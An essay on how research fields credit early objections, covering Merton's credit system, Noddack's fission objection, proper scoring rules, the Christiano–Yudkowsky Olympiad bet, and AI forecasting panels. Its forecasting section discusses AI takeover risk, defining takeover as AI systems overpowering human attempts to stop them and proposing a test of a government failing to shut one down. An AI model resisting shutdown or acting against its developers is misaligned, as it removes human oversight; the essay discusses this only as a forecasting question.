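# How research communities should credit early objections that later turn out correct

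## How research credit works and what counts as an early objection

An early objection is a stated reason for thinking that an accepted claim, method or plan is wrong, made before most of the field agrees, sometimes years before. The objection is vindicated when later evidence shows that the objector was wholly or partly right. Sociologists and historians of science have argued for decades about why fields are slow to listen. The practical questions are whether a field should reward the people who objected early, how it could do so, and whether the rewards would help it drop wrong approaches sooner.

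The chemist Ida Noddack made such an objection in 1934. Enrico Fermi and his colleagues in Rome had bombarded uranium with neutrons and reported signs of elements heavier than uranium. Noddack pointed out that they had not compared their products with all the lighter elements, and she suggested that the uranium nucleus might have broken into large pieces. Other researchers ignored her. Fermi received the 1938 Nobel Prize in Physics, partly for the supposed new elements. Within weeks, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, a much lighter element, in irradiated uranium, which was the evidence for nuclear fission. Hahn later received a Nobel Prize for this discovery, but Noddack did not share in either prize. In *Scientific Dissent*, Ernest Hook counts her claim as correct but ignored, though he thinks the initial scepticism was defensible because the supporting work came only later.

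### How scientists earn credit

Credit is the citations, prizes, jobs, funding and trust that a field gives for good work. The best-known account of it comes from the sociologist Robert Merton, who in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) described recognition by qualified peers as the coin of science. The highest form is an era named after a scientist, such as the Newtonian. The Nobel Prize ranks well below that, followed by named laws and constants, medals, chairs and membership of honorific societies. The most common form by far is the citation. Merton held that income, promotion and access to staff and equipment all derive from this recognition.

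Scientists own a finding, oddly, by giving it away. Merton traced the arrangement to Henry Oldenburg, the seventeenth-century editor of the Royal Society's *Transactions*, who coaxed secretive researchers into print by offering them a guaranteed claim to whatever they disclosed. Since recognition is the only property right a discoverer has, Merton thought it normal for scientists to care so much about getting there first. The priority rule is the custom behind that concern: credit for a discovery goes to whoever made it first. (It may also affect how researchers divide themselves among competing projects.)

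Peers give this recognition unevenly, and famous scientists tend to get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work, which Merton called the "Matthew effect". The biologists Richard Lewontin and Jack Hubby published two papers back to back from one joint project. The paper with Hubby as senior author had about 310 citations, and the one with the better-known Lewontin as senior author had about 525. They blamed the Matthew effect, though Hubby's paper described a method and Lewontin's applied it, which might account for some of the gap. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane gave S. K. Roy, a student of his without a doctorate, 95 per cent of the credit for some experiments on rice, but predicted that others would conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it." An unknown objector presumably runs the same risk. A warning that turns out wrong confirms people's low opinion of its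 author, and they may remember a correct one as the work of somebody more eminent who repeated it.

This system gives little credit for a correct warning, even when its author is famous. Researchers cite work they build on, so a method that works may be cited for decades, but when a warning works, people stop doing something, and nobody writes the papers that would have cited the warning. Meanwhile the mistaken claim keeps gaining credit, because a citation registers a claim in the archive whether the citing author accepts it or, in Merton's words, has "expressly rejected" it. Merton also described how a field can absorb an idea so thoroughly that people stop naming its source, which he called obliteration by incorporation. Warnings look especially prone to this, since a good one tends to become a routine check. Many other warnings never reach print, because the objector made them in a seminar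 or a referee's report.

Most scientists also have little career incentive to examine unconventional ideas, according to *Challenging dominant physics paradigms*, a study of physicists who dispute established theories. Objectors who turn out to be correct can still receive some credit. Historians now credit Noddack for her suggestion, and Hook wrote a chapter on it, though it appeared in 2002, more than twenty years after her death.

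### What people were early about, and how they were right

People who complain that a field ignored somebody often don't distinguish between objecting to a claim, making a rival prediction, and continuing a rejected research line (an ongoing programme of work built on one approach).

An objection gives a reason for doubting a claim and need not offer an alternative. Noddack's complaint about the missing comparisons was an objection, and it would have been fair even if Fermi had produced new elements. Her suggestion that the nucleus had split was a rival prediction. It implied that a chemist who looked would find much lighter elements among the products, as Hahn and Strassmann did. She did not build a line of research on it, but other people persist for decades without vindication. The electrochemist Martin Fleischmann claimed in 1989 to have produced nuclear reactions at ordinary temperatures.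 Nearly everyone who tried to repeat the result failed, but Hook notes that believers in cold fusion still publish in journals outside the mainstream.

The differences matter because each activity requires different evidence. A competent reader can assess an objection on the day it appears by checking the reasoning. A prediction needs a date, an outcome and some agreement about what would count as a failure. Continued work has to produce results. A person may carry on with it out of habit, or because the laboratory already owns the equipment, without having an argument against what the rest of the field is doing.

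Critics can also be right in different ways. The most impressive is to be right for the stated reason, as Noddack was about the lighter elements. A critic can also be right for a different reason. Suppose a critic says that a drug trial will fail because the dose is too low, and it fails because the drug acts on the wrong target. The critic predicted the outcome but misunderstood the cause, and a field that promoted the critic to advise on the next trial might regret it. Alfred Wegener was partly right. He held that the continents had moved, which geophysicists confirmed decades later, but his critics were right that the forces he proposed were far too weak to move them.

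An objection can also turn out correct by luck. If nine in ten new claims in a field fail, a person who objects to all of them will be right nine times in ten without helping anyone identify the claims that hold up. A count of correct objections therefore means little unless we also know what else the person objected to and how often claims of that kind fail.

### Why fields resist

Bernard Barber, a sociologist who had studied under Merton, examined scientists' own resistance to discoveries in his 1961 paper "Resistance by Scientists to Scientific Discovery". He noted in the subtitle that this source of resistance had not received the scrutiny given to religious and ideological ones. He pointed to scientists' attachment to existing theories and preferred methods, their regard for professional standing, and specialists' distrust of outsiders. The historian I. B. Cohen, in a review that Garfield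 (1992) published in *Science Historian I.B. Cohen Reviews Social Studies of Science*, remarked that people who imagine scientists welcoming every novelty tend to overlook the subject. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg, in a 2004 letter headed *resistance to scientific discovery*, counted 173 citations to Barber's paper.

The molecular geneticist Gunther Stent offered an explanation that blames the field less. In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), he called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to canonical, or generally accepted, knowledge. His main case was Oswald Avery, who reported with two colleagues in 1944 that purified DNA from one strain of bacteria could give another strain a heritable trait. This was good evidence that genes are made of DNA, but geneticists did very little with it beyond discussing it. Only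 one of the twenty essayists who marked the field's fiftieth anniversary in 1950 gave Avery more than a passing mention.

According to Stent, Avery's result was hard to accept because chemists thought DNA was a monotonous molecule, with the same four units repeating in regular order. Such a molecule could no more carry hereditary information than starch could. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that when a virus infects a bacterium, at least 80 per cent of the viral DNA enters the cell and at least 80 per cent of the protein stays outside. Geneticists could now connect Avery's result to what they already accepted, and opinion changed within months.

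Stent thought prematurity could be recognised at the time, not only in hindsight. He applied the idea to experiments of his own day that seemed to show memories passing from a trained animal to an untrained one through injected tissue extracts. Neurophysiologists mostly declined to check the reports, and Stent saw no point in their doing so even if the reports were true, because nothing then known about the brain could have explained the result. The chemist Michael Polanyi reasoned similarly about his own theory of how gases stick to solid surfaces, published between 1914 and 1916. The leading authorities found it so ridiculous that he believed defending it further would have ended his career, and chemists rediscovered it only in the 1950s. Polanyi still held that the error was unavoidable, because a field has to presume that evidence against its accepted picture is mistaken. Hook agrees,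 and quotes Polanyi's warning that cranks, frauds and bunglers would otherwise swamp the journals.

Lederberg disputed Stent's reading of the Avery case in *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity'*, which he submitted to Scientific American but the magazine did not publish. Hook's account is also more complicated than Stent's. Other microbiologists soon repeated the experiment in further species. Protein chemists, including an eminent colleague of Avery's, objected that traces of protein might have contaminated the extract. Their objection was wrong, but most geneticists lacked the biochemistry to judge it.

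The right remedy depends on whether Barber or Stent is correct. If rank and attachment to old theories keep people from listening, better incentives might help. If the steps connecting an objection to accepted knowledge are missing, a prize for being early would change little, and the objector would do best to follow Hook's advice and build the connection. Both explanations seem to apply to Noddack's paper. Nuclear physicists in 1934 had no accepted way to make sense of a nucleus splitting in two, so Stent's defence works for their neglect of her prediction. It works much less well for their neglect of her objection, because comparing an unknown substance with the known elements was ordinary chemistry.

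### The trouble with lists of vindicated outsiders

Most readers learn about early objectors from lists. *The puzzle of scientific progress* puts John Snow, who argued that contaminated water spread cholera, beside Wegener, and concludes that people and institutions repeatedly resist disruptive ideas. Works in Progress' *The genius of the amateur* opens with a draper who first observed bacteria, a clockmaker who solved the problem of longitude, a musician who discovered Uranus and a Hollywood actress who helped invent secure wireless communication. These people are on the lists because they were right, so the lists can't show how often outsiders are right. A list of twenty vindicated outsiders would look the same whether they came from forty attempts or four thousand, a success rate of one in two or one in two hundred.

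Some of the missing names are well known. Linus Pauling, among the greatest chemists of his century, claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could cure cancer, but trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. The molecular biologist Peter Duesberg denied that HIV causes AIDS. The South African government followed his advice, and Hook cites an estimate of more than 300,000 avoidable deaths. Both men had credentials and persistence, so those are poor ways to tell a good objector from a bad one. Matthew Nolan, in Scientific American's *Dissent in Science Is Essential--up to a Point*, adds that such dissenters regularly invoke Galileo, implying that they must be right because he also met resistance and was right. This argument makes the same selection error, since it ignores the objectors who met resistance and were wrong.

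The failed cases Hook lists are no more representative than the successes. He took them from an article he was answering, in which Henry Bauer had presented several of the same people as victims of a science that dismisses minority views. Both kinds of list leave out objectors whom the field believed at once, because their stories lack drama, and this makes fields look more stubborn than they are. Hook also points out that every new claim is a minority view when first stated. *Rebels? No, Simply Scientists*, a review of a book about unorthodox biologists, questions whether rebels form a distinct class, since a taxonomy of them would not differ from a taxonomy of scientists in general. To learn how often objectors are right, someone would have to record objections as people make them, before anyone knows the outcome, and later count how many were right.

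### AI alignment and four positions

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Researchers disagree about which methods will still work on much more capable systems, and the decisive evidence about a method may arrive only with the system it was meant for. This is one reason to worry about correcting mistakes late. When doctors abandon a bad treatment late, patients have already suffered, but the doctors can still change course. Some alignment researchers fear that developers may rely on a method because it worked on weaker systems, and that a stronger system will then act against their intentions in ways they cannot reverse. Even without such a disaster, a field that spends years on a failing line of research may be unable to make up the lost time, because AI systems keep improving in the meantime.

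People who want fields to correct themselves sooner disagree about what to reward. Some want researchers to keep prediction records, which are dated public lists of their forecasts with probabilities and outcomes, including failures, so that trust goes to those who forecast well. Others would treat criticism as research work, with publications, prizes and jobs for people who find the faults in a claim, whether or not they were early. Others want the people who were wrong to say publicly when their approach has failed and what they had believed about it. Opponents of all three proposals think being early deserves no special reward, because ordinary credit already goes to those who can show that they are right, and a bonus for being early would mostly produce more false alarms.

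## The case for scoring predictions in public

People who keep a prediction record have to commit to an event, a deadline and a probability beforehand, whereas people compile lists of vindicated outsiders once they know who was right.

A public, scored prediction records what someone said and when. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his forecasting tournaments, complains in Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* that experts favour hedges such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent. An objector who calls a drug trial's failure "a distinct possibility" can claim credit if the trial fails and deny having predicted anything if it works. People who say nothing beforehand are even freer to claim that they expected the result. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a post about AI and mathematics, the bettor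 wanted doubters to state their views in advance. He thought many had no settled view and could therefore find any result unsurprising afterwards.

A record also has to include the misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 its editors had settled five of the eleven predictions and judged one of those five correct. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The editors choose the most prominent predictions, so one in five is not an estimate of how well people forecast AI, and a single entry is very little evidence of how well Hinton or Musk does. A full record for either man would list everything he forecast, with probabilities.

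Unknown people probably have the most to gain from public scoring. Tetlock points out that high-status forecasters who give explicit numbers can usually do no better than tie, and they lose status if they miss. Haldane expected that others would credit him with the experiments of S. K. Roy, a student. Someone in Roy's position has little status to lose, and a good score counts the same whoever earns it.

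### How the logarithmic score works

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and an outcome into a number. The rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real belief. The obvious rule gives forecasters the probability they put on whatever happened, so someone who said 70 per cent gets 0.7 if the event occurs and 0.3 if it does not. This rewards exaggeration. If I believe the chance is 70 per cent and state a probability p, my expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest when p is 100 per cent. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) therefore classes the rule as improper.

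The logarithmic rule needs only a small change: the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster put on what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. Here is what a forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect from four different statements:

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
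| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 70% | −0.51 | −1.74 | −0.88 |
| 90% | −0.15 | −3.32 | −1.10 |
| 99% | −0.01 | −6.64 | −2.00 |

Under a logarithmic score, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70 per cent likely but states 99 per cent gains half a bit if it happens and loses almost five if it doesn't. More generally, a forecaster who believes the probability is q and states p has an expected score of q log₂ p + (1 − q) log₂(1 − p). The slope of this score with respect to p is proportional to q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest when p equals q.

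A forecaster's scores on independent questions add up to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the whole set of outcomes. Suppose a forecaster put 80, 50 and 90 per cent on three independent things that all happened. The probability they gave to the whole set is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, and log₂ 0.36 is −1.47, the sum of the three scores. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains the rule as a ranking of forecasters by the probability they gave to everything that happened. When two people forecast the same question, the difference between their scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a person who gave the outcome twice the probability that the other did scores one bit higher. A reader who had trusted them equally, and had no other evidence, would now favour the higher scorer two to one.

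The best known of the other proper rules is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. The choice can change who wins, because proper rules need not rank imperfect forecasters in the same order (Du, 2020, *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*). Imagine ten events that all happen. Ann gives nine of them 99 per cent and the tenth 0.1 per cent, and Bob gives all ten 65 per cent. Ann has the better Brier total, 1.00 against 1.23. Bob has the better logarithmic score, −6.2 bits against −10.1, because Ann was nearly certain that the tenth event would not happen. For warnings about rare disasters, the logarithmic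 rule seems the better choice. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a one in a hundred chance scores 3.3 bits more than someone who gave it one in a thousand, whereas their Brier scores barely differ.

The score also gives no credit to a critic who simply objects to everything. If nine in ten claims in a field fail, a critic who gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of failing averages −0.47 bits, the same as anyone who quotes the failure rate. A critic who says 99 per cent every time does worse, averaging −0.68 bits. To score better than −0.47, a critic has to know something about which claims will hold up.

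### The Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky are prominent alignment researchers who have long disagreed about how abruptly powerful AI will arrive. In November 2021 they looked for a question on which they would give different probabilities, and found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for the world's best school students. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level in one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. Christiano published the terms in February 2022 as *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. After emailing Yudkowsky, he treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16 per cent.

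If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit on Christiano. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92/0.84), about 0.13 bits, which he rounded to an eighth. Christiano's gain would be smaller because both men thought a gold unlikely, so another year without one would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was better. Each could expect a small gain on his own probabilities, 0.04 bits for Christiano and 0.05 for Yudkowsky.

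In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental models had each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Math Olympiad, just enough for gold. Manifold's betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was due to resolve to yes if either Yudkowsky or Christiano acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. According to a comment under the original post, Christiano confirmed it and the market resolved, so Yudkowsky won his bit.

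Christiano had also written down in advance how losing would change his other beliefs. He expected to raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to perhaps 40 per cent, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt transition, from 30 to 50 per cent. I think more people should do this, because it makes it harder for the loser to decide afterwards that the question never mattered.

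He was just as explicit about what the bet did not test. In a list headed "uninformative", he wrote that it mostly tested one intuition about a field he had never worked in. It had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. It couldn't test whether extrapolating trends works, because there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. Theorem proving was neither crowded nor economically important, so the bet also couldn't test his views that progress is continuous in crowded areas and that investors put a lot of money into economically important ones. Those two views were much closer to what he and Yudkowsky disagreed about.

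Christiano's post originally added that an observer who had weighted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter found this far too strong for a question that neither had studied much, and suggested multiplying Yudkowsky's weight by about 1.05 after a win and Christiano's by 1.005. Christiano largely agreed and moved the sentence to a footnote. Doubling is correct arithmetic if nothing else is known about two forecasters, but readers knew plenty about these two. The bet also compared a few hours of thought by each man, when the interesting comparison was between their models of AI. Another commenter had simply posted an estimate of 30 per cent, on a hunch that the problem would prove easier than most people thought. By the same formula that commenter beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits and Christiano by 1.9, and nobody would hand over the field's research agenda on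 the strength of it. (One correct forecast can mislead even more when it is an extreme one.)

The wording left room for luck too. Before the contest, a former medallist who had served on the jury of a harder competition warned Christiano that a gold depended heavily on which problems came up. In a year like 2015, he wrote, an AI might score 35 points without being remotely able to solve the sixth problem, which was combinatorics. In 2025, both systems scored exactly 35 and failed on the sixth problem, which was again combinatorics. Christiano's other forecast, which gave an AI only a 4 per cent chance of solving the hardest problem, therefore fared much better. Yudkowsky had given no probability for that outcome, so the two can't be compared on it.

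Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) makes the most detailed argument that the result revealed little. The contest usually has two hard problems, but in 2025 it had one. Evan Chen, the US team's coach, rated the five problems that the systems solved between 5 and 25 on his difficulty scale, and the sixth a "brutal" 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. The gold therefore mainly showed that models had become more reliable, since they produced five complete proofs with a single submission each. I find this convincing about July 2025. It defends Christiano's 8 per cent less well, because Epoch AI compares the result with what models could do that spring, and nobody in early 2022 expected models to be that capable by then either. But with a normal set of problems the same systems might have missed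 gold, and Christiano would then have gained his eighth of a bit even though his forecast was no better.

### Turning a warning into a forecast

Most warnings come without a probability. In November 2026 Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by saying that there was "a high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. Field (2026) reported this as an alarm bell in *'Sock puppets'*. The warning has a deadline, but to score it we would also need a numerical probability, an event that observers can recognise and someone to judge whether it happened.

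Christiano, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. This conveys the idea well, but a judge would have trouble applying it if, for example, AI systems ran most large companies in 2029 and governments could in principle switch them off but didn't want to. A scorable version has to specify something visible, even if it covers less. One possible version is that, by 9 November 2029, a national government will have publicly ordered the shutdown of an AI system and failed for thirty days to achieve it.

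Christiano's estimate of the risk is harder to pin down. Asked how high a "high risk" was, he said it was hard to say, but that if development continued as fast as possible, a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". He hoped the real figure was lower, because governments might intervene. A week later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, discussed this alongside the lecture and gave the figure as about 10 per cent. Taken literally, though, Christiano's wording fits any risk above roughly 3 per cent, which is closer by ratio to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

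Christiano's coin-flip forecast is also conditional, because it applies only if AI is developed as fast as possible. If governments slow development, nobody can score it. Somebody would have to define "as fast as possible" in advance, and Christiano would have to give an unconditional forecast as well, so that at least one of the two can always be scored.

The main difficulty in scoring predictions of an AI takeover is that, if it happens, there may be nobody left to record the result. If it doesn't, a person who said 50 per cent scores almost one bit worse under a logarithmic scoring rule than a person who said 1 per cent. Anyone who forecasts such a catastrophe can therefore lose credit but has practically no way to gain it. Christiano encountered this problem in 2022, when he and Yudkowsky looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely and found no clean disagreement that would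 resolve "before the end of days".

Someone who warns of a catastrophe should also predict earlier events that they think are much more likely than their critics do, and that people would survive to judge. Christiano made one such prediction on the podcast when he gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down, although scoring it would require a test for "superintelligence". He could draw others from the lecture, where he said that recent months had brought roughly what one might expect to see shortly before something very bad. A dated list of those developments, with a probability for each, would let readers check how strongly he had expected them.

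Ordinary scientific objections are easier to convert into forecasts. Noddack could have written in 1934 that if a chemist compared Fermi's products with all the known elements, there was a 30 per cent chance of finding one much lighter than uranium. Her forecast would have gone unscored until Hahn and Strassmann did the chemistry in 1938. Other researchers can see from a conditional forecast which experiment would settle the matter, but they may still choose not to run it.

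### What scored forecasts have achieved

Social scientists have the most experience with scoring predictions in public, mainly from efforts to repeat published studies. In *Using Prediction Markets to Estimate the Reproducibility of Scientific Research* (2015), Anna Dreber and colleagues let researchers trade contracts that paid out if a psychology finding replicated, meaning that a new team got the same result. The final price can be read as the traders' joint estimate of the probability of replication. For 29 of the 41 completed replications (71 per cent), the price was on the correct side of 50 per cent. Colin Camerer and colleagues did the same in 2018 for 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. On average, the traders expected 63 per cent of the experiments to replicate, and 13 of the 21 (62 per cent) did.

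These results support the claim that people in a field often have a fair idea which findings are weak before anyone has refuted them. Markets may not be needed to collect that knowledge. When Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled 103 such studies in 2021, market prices were right 73 per cent of the time and simple surveys 71 per cent. But the conditions were unusually favourable to forecasters. An organiser had already paid for every replication, the results came within months or a few years, and the teams had agreed beforehand on what would count as success.

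On the Social Science Prediction Platform, which the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Eva Vivalt helped to found in 2020, researchers describe a study they are about to run and other people predict what it will find. Readers can then see whether the result surprised anyone, which protects the researchers from colleagues who say they knew it all along. The idea grew partly out of an experiment on what motivates people to work, for which DellaVigna and Devin Pope collected predictions from 208 academic experts. They reported in *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018) that experts with more citations or higher academic rank were not more accurate. They could also use accuracy on some of the questions to pick out non-experts who beat the experts on the rest. I know of no better evidence that a record of predictions can identify good judges whom the ordinary credit system misses, though it comes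 from one experiment with one simple task.

The largest effort in AI is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched publicly in November 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts and the general public about AI's capabilities and effects. The panel has more than 330 experts and, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, 60 superforecasters, people with very accurate records in earlier tournaments on geopolitics. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* explains that LEAP's eighth survey repeated a question from its first, about AI's impact on society by 2040. Readers can now see how panellists change their minds as well as whether they were right.

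Forecasters have done poorly in the early results. In the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best 2026 score on a coding benchmark would be 14 per cent, and a model soon reached 33 per cent. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He gives the example that in the summer of 2026 they put only a 5 per cent chance on AI solving a Millennium Problem, a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, before the end of the year. A forecast of 5 per cent scores −4.3 bits when the event happens, compared with −1 for a forecast of 50 per cent.

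The superforecasters earned their places with good scores and then did badly on AI. Their scores came mostly from questions about elections, wars and treaties, and skill at those questions seems to transfer poorly to AI. I take this as a reason to keep credit from a record close to the subject in which the person earned it, rather than as a failure of prediction records. The forecasters' bias came to light only because their predictions were on record. Without dated numbers, they could now say that they had always considered rapid progress a distinct possibility.

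### Practical objections

Many questions take years to resolve. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. A doctoral student can't wait that long for credit. The usual solution is to ask about nearer events, which works when they are good evidence about the distant ones. AI now advances so fast that a one-year question can cover substantial progress, so slow resolution is a smaller problem in that field than it was in 2019. It is still a serious problem for claims about what happens when AI systems become much more capable than people.

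People also argue about wording, which has caused trouble for LEAP twice. Its panellists gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models. The ruling fits the question's wording, but a panellist who had foreseen a government cutting off access to a leading model would reasonably feel cheated. The earlier problem arose when the institute asked panellists what share of the panel would later choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI progress, then mistakenly reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A panellist who expects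 23 per cent of the panel to call progress rapid might still think there is almost no chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out the error in the comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected the post and the report.

Bettors have found partial remedies. The parties to the $500 wager named a third person to settle any disagreement. Yudkowsky said in advance that he was forecasting whether the technical capability would exist, so that a rule requiring the AI to be open source could not decide the bet. Manifold let either Yudkowsky or Christiano concede, which avoided an argument over whether OpenAI's unofficial entry qualified. Conceding requires a loser as candid as Christiano, and I doubt it would work between people who dislike each other or have money at stake.

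I think the most serious objection to public scoring is that rivals often agree about everything that will resolve soon. Yudkowsky complained that he had named several striking events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in a four-year period before the world ends, or a single AI model costing ten trillion dollars to train. Christiano offered to bet on fast growth, but noted that Yudkowsky was unlikely to win before 2045 unless the world ended. The biggest disagreements tend to be about distant catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of human extinction within decades with experts' estimate of a 2 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050.

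One answer is to make many bets. At the 0.04 or 0.05 bits expected from the Olympiad question, a reader who began by trusting both men equally would need around 70 or 80 independent questions to reach ten-to-one odds. It helps much more to find questions on which the forecasts are further apart. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, found one in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil puts this at about 20 per cent. If we take Kokotajlo's probability as 50 per cent, a yes would give him 1.3 bits and a no would give Erdil 0.7. About a dozen such questions would be enough to reach ten-to-one odds. The two men described the gap as not very large, which is true by the usual standards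 of public argument, but the question is far more informative than the Olympiad bet and will resolve in just over two years.

Some objections contain no forecast at all, such as Noddack's complaint about the missing comparisons, and a prediction record has nowhere to put them.

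## The case for rewarding criticism as research work

People who want fields to treat criticism as research work think experts should judge a criticism the way they judge a new method, by whether it is correct and how much it matters. In 1934, Ida Noddack published a paper complaining that Fermi's group had left out the lighter elements. A chemist who read it could have checked this within a day, so supporters of this view would have given her credit then, without waiting for the discovery of fission.

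Judging critics by their arguments also depends less on luck. Suppose a critic points out that a drug trial had no control group, and the drug turns out to work. A forecaster who had predicted failure would lose points, but the critic was still right that the trial was poor evidence.

Noddack's case also shows the weakness of this view, because she published and the experts who read her work misjudged it. Early credit works only if a field's referees can recognise a good criticism before events settle the matter, even though most of them accept the claim under attack. Sometimes they can, as an example in *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows. In 2022, a paper won an award at ICML, a large machine learning conference, for which its authors had claimed that developers could protect the privacy of people in a dataset by condensing the data before training a model on it. Nicholas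 Carlini and colleagues replied the same year that the method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative. They also showed that the proof assumed something stronger than it concluded, which made the theorem meaningless. A referee could confirm this flaw by reading the proof.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues want the main machine learning conferences to open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. A refutation is a published work that mainly shows an earlier published claim to be wrong or misleading. Machine learning researchers much prefer conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to journals, but journals have better ways to correct mistakes. A journal can print a critical comment, attach a correction or force a retraction. The large conferences have no editorial board to remove a flawed paper after acceptance and no procedure for attaching a correction. They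 also can't make authors withdraw a paper, and authors rarely do so voluntarily, even when they admit the mistake.

ICLR lets outsiders comment publicly on submissions. Rylan Schaeffer, the proposal's lead author, used this to accuse a 2025 submission's authors of suppressing contrary evidence. The official in charge of the paper rejected it, but the conference overruled that decision and gave the paper a spotlight. This is Schaeffer's account of events. Other critics use social media, where nobody referees them and the size of their following matters too much. Their criticisms can be very hard to find later. Researchers have cited Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as numbers, nearly 14,000 times. One of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible, but readers had to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

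Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect better reviewing to solve the problem. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold increase in less than a decade. Reviewers are unpaid, many must review because they submitted a paper, and they have a few weeks. Finding a deep flaw and demonstrating it properly takes much longer, so the proposal would let critics work on a published paper for as long as they need and submit their critiques to a later conference.

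The track would use the conference's normal timetable and peer review, probably starting with a pilot. Referees would ask whether the criticism is rigorous, concerns something central to the original paper, and helps later researchers. They would also consider how influential the criticised work is and how much the criticism changes the field's understanding. The conference would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticises, as journals do with corrections. NeurIPS set a precedent in 2021, when it opened a separate track for datasets and benchmarks because its main track gave people too little reason to work on them.

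Main tracks sometimes accept criticism and even give it prizes. In 2021 NeurIPS gave an award to Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, who had re-examined more than 16 prominent papers in deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error, and found that many of the reported improvements were not real. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that some of those papers were six years old by then, and that most critics have a harder time. Referees who never cared about the original claim won't be excited to learn that it is false, and those who helped to produce it may be hostile. Andreas Kirsch sent a critical study to *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that explicitly invites such work, and still had to argue hard against the referees' indifference.

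### The optimizer and the collapsing models

Their best example of a lost criticism concerns an optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. A faster optimizer could save developers a lot of money. To show that a new one is faster, researchers compare it with a standard one. Both have settings, such as how large each adjustment should be, and a standard optimizer with badly chosen settings will lose to almost any alternative. In 2024 Liu and colleagues reported that their new optimizer beat a widely used one. Keller Jordan, another researcher, found that they had tuned the old one improperly. He posted this on Twitter and later said publicly that he hadn't written a paper about it because the research community wouldn't value one.

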